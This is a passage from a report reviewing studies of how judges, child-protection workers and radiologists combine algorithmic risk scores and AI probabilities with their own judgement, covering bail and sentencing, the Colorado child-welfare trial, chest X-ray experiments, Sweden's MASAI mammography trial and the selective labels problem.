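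The acceptance rule from earlier in the report shows how this could work. Suppose a judge counts the blame for a release that goes wrong as a loss of 100 and any detention, necessary or not, as a loss of 20. She will release a defendant if she thinks the chance of trouble is below 20 ÷ 100, or 20%. If a recommendation to release halves the blame, the threshold rises to 20 ÷ 50, or 40%. She will now release someone with a 30% chance of trouble, although her estimate of that chance has not changed. To an observer, this looks the same as trusting the algorithm's prediction.

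Judges also differed in how readily they followed recommendations. In another version of the paper, Albright reports that lenient recommendations widened the gap in lenient bail between Black and white defendants with identical scores. This could happen, for example, if the judges who most often follow recommendations see mainly white defendants. An algorithm can therefore add to unequal treatment even when it gives two people the same score and advice.

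### Scores at sentencing

At sentencing, a judge has to consider punishment as well as the risk of further crime. *Algorithmic Risk Assessment in the Hands of Humans* (Stevenson and Doleac, 2024) evaluated what happened when courts adopted risk assessments for sentencing. The study was not a randomised trial. Judges changed their sentences in response to the assessments but systematically departed from the associated recommendations. The researchers detected no improvement in public safety and no fall in incarceration.

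An earlier version of *Algorithmic Risk Assessment in the Hands of Humans* reports that defendants with higher scores received longer sentences and those with lower scores received shorter ones, but that judges appeared to use the scores less over time. Judges were also consistently lenient towards young defendants, despite their high risk of reoffending.

Judges may show this leniency even when they understand and trust the score. A judge may agree that a 19-year-old is likely to reoffend and still think he is less to blame than a 40-year-old who committed the same crime. His age then raises his score but lowers his sentence. Counting this as under-reliance on the score would assume that preventing crime is the only purpose of a sentence. If sentences also serve other purposes, the lack of a public safety gain is partly a result of judges pursuing those.

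Presenting an early version of the sentencing research, Doleac (2019) reported that defendants who scored just above the cut-off for "low-risk" were 6 to 7 percentage points more likely to go to prison or jail than those just below it. The two groups should have nearly the same risk, so the jump probably comes from the category and the advice attached to it. A judge who saw only the number would have had little reason to treat them so differently. But no group of judges saw the number alone, so we don't know how much a different display would have reduced the jump.

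### Erroneous scores in child protection

Child protection agencies receive far more reports than they can investigate. In Allegheny County, Pennsylvania, workers who take reports by phone see a score from 1 to 20 for the likelihood that a child will experience serious problems, such as removal from the home. Because of a fault in the system, they sometimes saw a wrong score. *A Case for Humans-in-the-Loop* (De-Arteaga et al., 2020) uses the county's records to examine how workers responded.

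The workers' decisions changed markedly after the county introduced the tool, which suggests they paid attention to its scores. But they were less likely to follow a score when it was wrong, even though they sometimes needed a supervisor's approval to override it.

They could do this because the fault affected information about a family's history with child welfare services, and workers could look up the correct history themselves, as *The State of AI Ethics Report (October 2020)* explains in its summary of the study. They also drew on their experience and outside information to send some cases with low scores for investigation.

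This is encouraging evidence that workers relied on the scores appropriately, but they were well placed to notice this error. If a family's earlier problems had happened in another state and appeared in neither the score nor the files, workers would have had no correct information to check the score against. The fault also wasn't randomly assigned, so families with wrong scores may have differed from the others in ways that made workers more or less likely to investigate.

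### A randomised trial with 4,681 children

*Better Together?* (Grimon and Mills, 2025) tested a similar tool in a Colorado county over 17 months. The trial randomly assigned households to have their scores available to workers or hidden. Teams of about five people discussed each report of possible abuse or neglect and decided to investigate about 30% of them. The teams chose whether to consult the tool and did so in at least 73% of the cases where it was available.

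The tool predicted the chance that the agency would place a child in foster care within two years. It relied mainly on the family's past contact with the agency and did not use the new allegation. Workers saw a rank from 1 to 20, with the highest score in the household most prominent. A corner of the screen also gave the predicted probability:

| Score | Chance of removal from home |
|---|---|
| 1 | less than 0.5% |
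| 15 | 14% |
| 20 | 48% |

A score of 15 sounds high but means a chance of about one in seven. Workers knew the scale was uneven but appear to have discussed only the rank, not the probability.

Grimon and Mills used statewide hospital records to measure harm to the children. Their main measure combines six kinds of hospital visit that can indicate abuse or neglect, such as visits for injuries or exposure to drugs. This index was 0.05 standard deviations lower when the tool was available (p = 0.046). Admissions involving injuries fell by 21%, from about 17 to 13 per 100 children. The share of children in the worst 1% on the index fell from 1.5% to 0.6%, or about 20 children.

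The evidence is good but not conclusive. All six kinds of visit became less common, but no single decline was significant at the usual 5% level. The researchers had chosen the six outcomes in advance but not the way they combined them, although other ways of combining them gave similar results. New reports to the agency and removals did not clearly change, and the trial was too small to detect even fairly large changes in removals.

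Surprisingly, the chance that workers would investigate a child was about the same across the whole range of scores, with or without the tool. Someone who measured reliance by how closely decisions followed the score would have concluded that the tool had no effect.

The tool changed which children the workers chose to investigate. Among children they decided not to investigate, later harm was 0.06 standard deviations lower when the tool was available, which suggests they left fewer endangered children without a visit. Among children they chose to investigate, investigators found injuries in about 11% of cases with the tool and 6% without it. The investigators usually did not know the scores, so the scores are unlikely to have made them look harder.

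Grimon and Mills think the score saved workers the effort of piecing together a family's history and let them concentrate on what had changed. With the tool available, the teams' notes were 4.1 percentage points more likely to mention siblings or custody and 4.3 points more likely to include words such as "new" or "prior". The benefits came mostly in difficult cases, including those where teams expressed uncertainty in their notes.

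Workers may also have considered how much a visit would help, which is different from how much danger a child is in. Suppose one family has a 48% chance of having a child removed, but investigators visited it last month and another visit would reduce the chance by only 1 point. A second family has a 14% chance, which a visit would reduce by 5 points. Workers with time for one visit should choose the second family despite its lower score. In the trial, investigators had visited 30% of the children with the highest score within the previous year.

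The researchers estimated what would have happened if the agency had investigated the 30% of children with the highest scores. Even with assumptions that favoured this rule, the workers with the tool did about as well or slightly better. This is only an estimate, because the law did not allow a trial group in which the algorithm decided alone.

The scores may also have reduced unequal treatment. In the group without scores, Black children with below-average risk were much more likely to face an investigation than other children with similar risk. With scores available, the rates were similar. But the sample included only 170 Black children, so the size of the change is very uncertain.

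Another possibility is that the particular numbers mattered little, and seeing any score reminded workers to think about the family's history. The trial had no group that received such a reminder without a score. Grimon and Mills consider this only a partial explanation, because the changes in discussions and decisions varied with the score.

### Radiologists and AI probabilities

The social workers appear to have combined the algorithm's output well with information it lacked. Radiologists did not combine the two kinds of information well in an experiment by Agarwal, Moehring and colleagues (2026), *Combining Human Expertise with Artificial Intelligence*. In the study, 227 professional radiologists read chest X-rays from 324 past patients. The researchers randomly varied whether the radiologists saw the AI's probability for each condition, the patient's clinical history, both or neither.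 Most of these conditions have no definitive test, so the researchers compared each reading with the average opinion of five chest specialists.

The AI agreed with the specialists more closely than 78% of the radiologists did. A perfect combination of the AI's probabilities and the radiologists' readings would have done better still. When the radiologists saw the AI's probabilities, the average gap between their probabilities and the AI's shrank by about 18%. But their readings did not become more accurate on average, and the radiologists took about 4% longer. Clinical history, by contrast, brought their readings about 4% closer to the specialists' opinion.

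Agarwal and colleagues explain this with a model of how people combine two sources of evidence. It uses log-odds, the logarithm of the chance that a condition is present divided by the chance that it is absent:

final log-odds = b × (AI's log-odds − log-odds of the base rate) + d × (log-odds of own reading)

The base rate is how common the condition is among all the patients. The number b is the weight a radiologist gives to the AI's evidence, and d is the weight she gives to her own reading. If the two sources were independent, both weights should be 1. The estimated weights were 0.26 for the AI's evidence and 0.88 for her own reading.

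Suppose 10% of patients have a certain condition, the AI gives one patient a 40% chance of having it, and a radiologist's own reading puts the chance at 5%. If she gave the AI's prediction and her own reading equal weights of 1, she would settle on 24%. With the estimated weights, she settles on 11%. Agarwal and colleagues call this underweighting of the AI's prediction "automation neglect".

The radiologists made a second mistake, which does more to explain why the AI sometimes harmed their readings. They treated the AI's evidence as independent of their own, although the AI had analysed the same X-ray. Suppose the radiologist in the example saw the shadow that led to the AI's 40% figure, but knew from the patient's history that it was an old scar. She had already taken the shadow into account when she settled on 5%, so the AI's figure gives her no new information. By moving to 11%, she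 counts the shadow twice.

To test this, the researchers sorted the readings by where a person who ignored the overlap would move. The last column of the table shows how much the average distance from the specialists' opinion, on a scale from 0 to 1, changed with the AI's probability on display. Negative numbers are improvements.

| Movement of someone who ignores the overlap | Share of readings | Change in distance |
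|---|---|---|
| In the right direction and not too far | 25% | −0.095 |
| In the right direction but possibly too far | 52% | +0.032 |
| In the wrong direction | 23% | +0.042 |

The improvements in the first group roughly cancelled out the losses in the other two. The AI helped most when it was confident that a condition was absent, and did harm when it gave a mid-range probability. This counts against the idea that showing an AI's uncertainty protects people. The radiologists could see that the AI was unsure, but they still moved away from better readings of their own because of its figures.

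Only 16% of those who answered a survey at the end thought the AI was inaccurate, and 13% thought it was unlikely to be helpful in practice. Most therefore viewed the AI favourably but gave it too little weight, which again shows that trust and reliance can differ. Simply urging them to rely on it more would not have solved the second problem. Individual results also varied widely around the averages, and 48% of radiologists did better with the AI.

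Agarwal and colleagues conclude that most X-rays should go either to the AI alone or to a radiologist who doesn't see its output. For one common finding, they estimate that if a missed diagnosis is serious enough, radiologists should read about half the cases, mostly without the AI. This advice depends on radiologists continuing to make the same mistakes, and if they learned to combine the evidence properly, they should see the AI's output in many more cases. The participants had seen 50 examples of the AI's output in training but did not find out during the experiment which of their readings were right.

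### A score that decides how many people look

A hospital can use a risk score without asking anyone to weigh it against their own judgement. Breast screening programmes in Europe often have two radiologists read every mammogram. In Sweden's randomised MASAI trial, a risk score instead determined whether one or two radiologists read each mammogram. According to Lund University, the AI also marked suspicious areas on the images.

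*Interval cancer, sensitivity, and specificity comparing AI-supported mammography screening* (Gommers, Hernström, Josefsson and colleagues, 2026) reports the final results of the trial, which randomly assigned 105,934 women to AI-supported screening or standard double reading. The main outcome was the rate of interval cancers, which are cancers that screening did not find but doctors diagnosed before the next screening or within two years. The table combines interval cancer rates from a HealthDay (2026) summary with accuracy figures from Epocrates.

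| Measure | With AI | Standard double reading |
|---|---|---|
| Interval cancers per 1,000 women | 1.55 | 1.76 |
| Sensitivity (share of cancers that screening found) | 80.5% | 73.8% |
| Specificity (share of women without cancer whom screening cleared) | 98.5% | 98.5% |

The trial found that the new procedure was not worse than double reading by more than an acceptable margin. The interval cancer rate was 12% lower, with roughly 82 cancers instead of 93, but this difference could be due to chance. Women in the AI group also had fewer interval cancers of the more dangerous kinds.

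The rise in sensitivity was statistically significant, but it came mostly from finding more cancers at screening. The figures in the table imply that screening found about 6.4 cancers per 1,000 women with AI and 5.0 without. If the interval cancer rate had stayed at 1.76, sensitivity would still have risen to 78%. Finding a cancer early can save a life, but some of the extra cancers might have grown so slowly that they would never have caused harm.

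The procedure also saved work, cutting the number of readings by 44% in earlier results that Kohli (2026) summarises in *AI-Supported Mammography detected more cancers during screening*.

These results are better than those of the radiologists in Agarwal and colleagues' experiment, but they do not show that the Swedish radiologists were better at judging when to trust the AI. A hospital can use a score to allocate work better even if no radiologist sees it. Suppose 60 of 10,000 mammograms show cancer, the first radiologist to read them finds 75% of the cancers, and a second finds 75% of those the first missed. Reading every mammogram twice takes 20,000 readings and finds about 56 cancers. Now suppose the 1,000 mammograms with the highest scores contain 50 of the 60 cancers, and only those 1,000 get a second reading. The hospital then finds about 54 cancers with 11,000 readings, which is 45%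 fewer readings.

In this example, nobody accepted or rejected any advice. The results suggest that the marks on the images may have helped the Swedish radiologists find cancers they would have overlooked. The radiologists may also have accepted some wrong marks and dismissed some correct ones. To measure this, researchers would need each radiologist's reading before and after she saw the marks. The trial compared two complete procedures, which is the right comparison for a hospital choosing between them, but it does not show how much of the benefit came from the marks and how much from the allocation of readings.

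### Outcomes that nobody observes

Researchers usually know the right answer to every case in an experiment, but in the field, the decision itself often determines whether anyone learns it. For example, a court can observe whether a defendant commits a crime while awaiting trial only if the judge releases him. Researchers call this the selective labels problem.

Suppose 100 defendants have the same risk score. The judge releases 70, and 16 of them (23%) are later charged with a new crime. She detains the other 30 against the score's recommendation. If they were like the defendants she released, about 7 would have been charged with a new crime, and she detained 23 people unnecessarily. But if she noticed signs of danger that the score missed, perhaps 24 of the 30 would have been charged. The records are the same in both cases, so they can't show whether detaining the 30 was a mistake or good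 judgement.

The missing outcomes also affect the score. Green and Chen had to build their model from defendants whom judges had released, because they needed to know what each one did after release. If judges had detained the most dangerous people for reasons that did not appear in the data, a model built this way would underestimate the risk for similar people, even if it was well calibrated on released defendants.

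The other studies avoid the problem, but each method has a drawback. Agarwal and colleagues had specialists assess every X-ray, so their standard doesn't depend on which patients received further tests, but it treats a condition as absent if most of the specialists overlooked it. In the MASAI trial, cancers that emerged after screening revealed some of the errors among women whom radiologists had cleared, but slow-growing cancers may take longer than two years to appear.

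Grimon and Mills used hospital records, which cover children whether or not the agency investigated. Random assignment also made the two groups similar at the start, so a difference in average harm is good evidence that the tool had an effect, but not evidence of whether any particular decision was right. If workers visit a child and she stays healthy, the visit may have protected her, or she may never have been in danger.

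### Score, format and incentives

Even with complete outcome data, it would be hard to say why the Colorado trial succeeded when Kentucky's reform changed so little. Colorado's workers saw a rank, while Kentucky's judges received a recommendation. The workers decided in teams and had a new allegation that the score did not include. A judge may face public blame if someone she releases commits a crime, but nobody blames her for detaining someone who would not have committed one. The two scores predicted different events and probably differed in quality. Any of these differences could explain the contrast, and more studies of this kind would not show which one did.

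Researchers can separate some of these influences by changing one at a time. Agarwal and colleagues varied the information radiologists received and found that clinical history helped but the AI's probabilities did not. They also offered some radiologists a bonus of up to $120 for accuracy, which made no significant difference to the AI's effect. But a small bonus is very different from the threat of a lawsuit, and the readings had no consequences for patients. In a 2021 experiment on loans and pretrial release, Green and Chen found that seeing a risk score can also shift lay people's priorities. Outside experiments, such a shift is hard to distinguish from a change in how much people trust the score.

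None of these studies randomly varied the format while keeping the score the same. The Colorado tool would have suited such a test because its screen already showed both a rank and a probability. Researchers could have shown some teams only "15 out of 20" and others only "14% chance of removal" to test whether the format affects which children they investigate.
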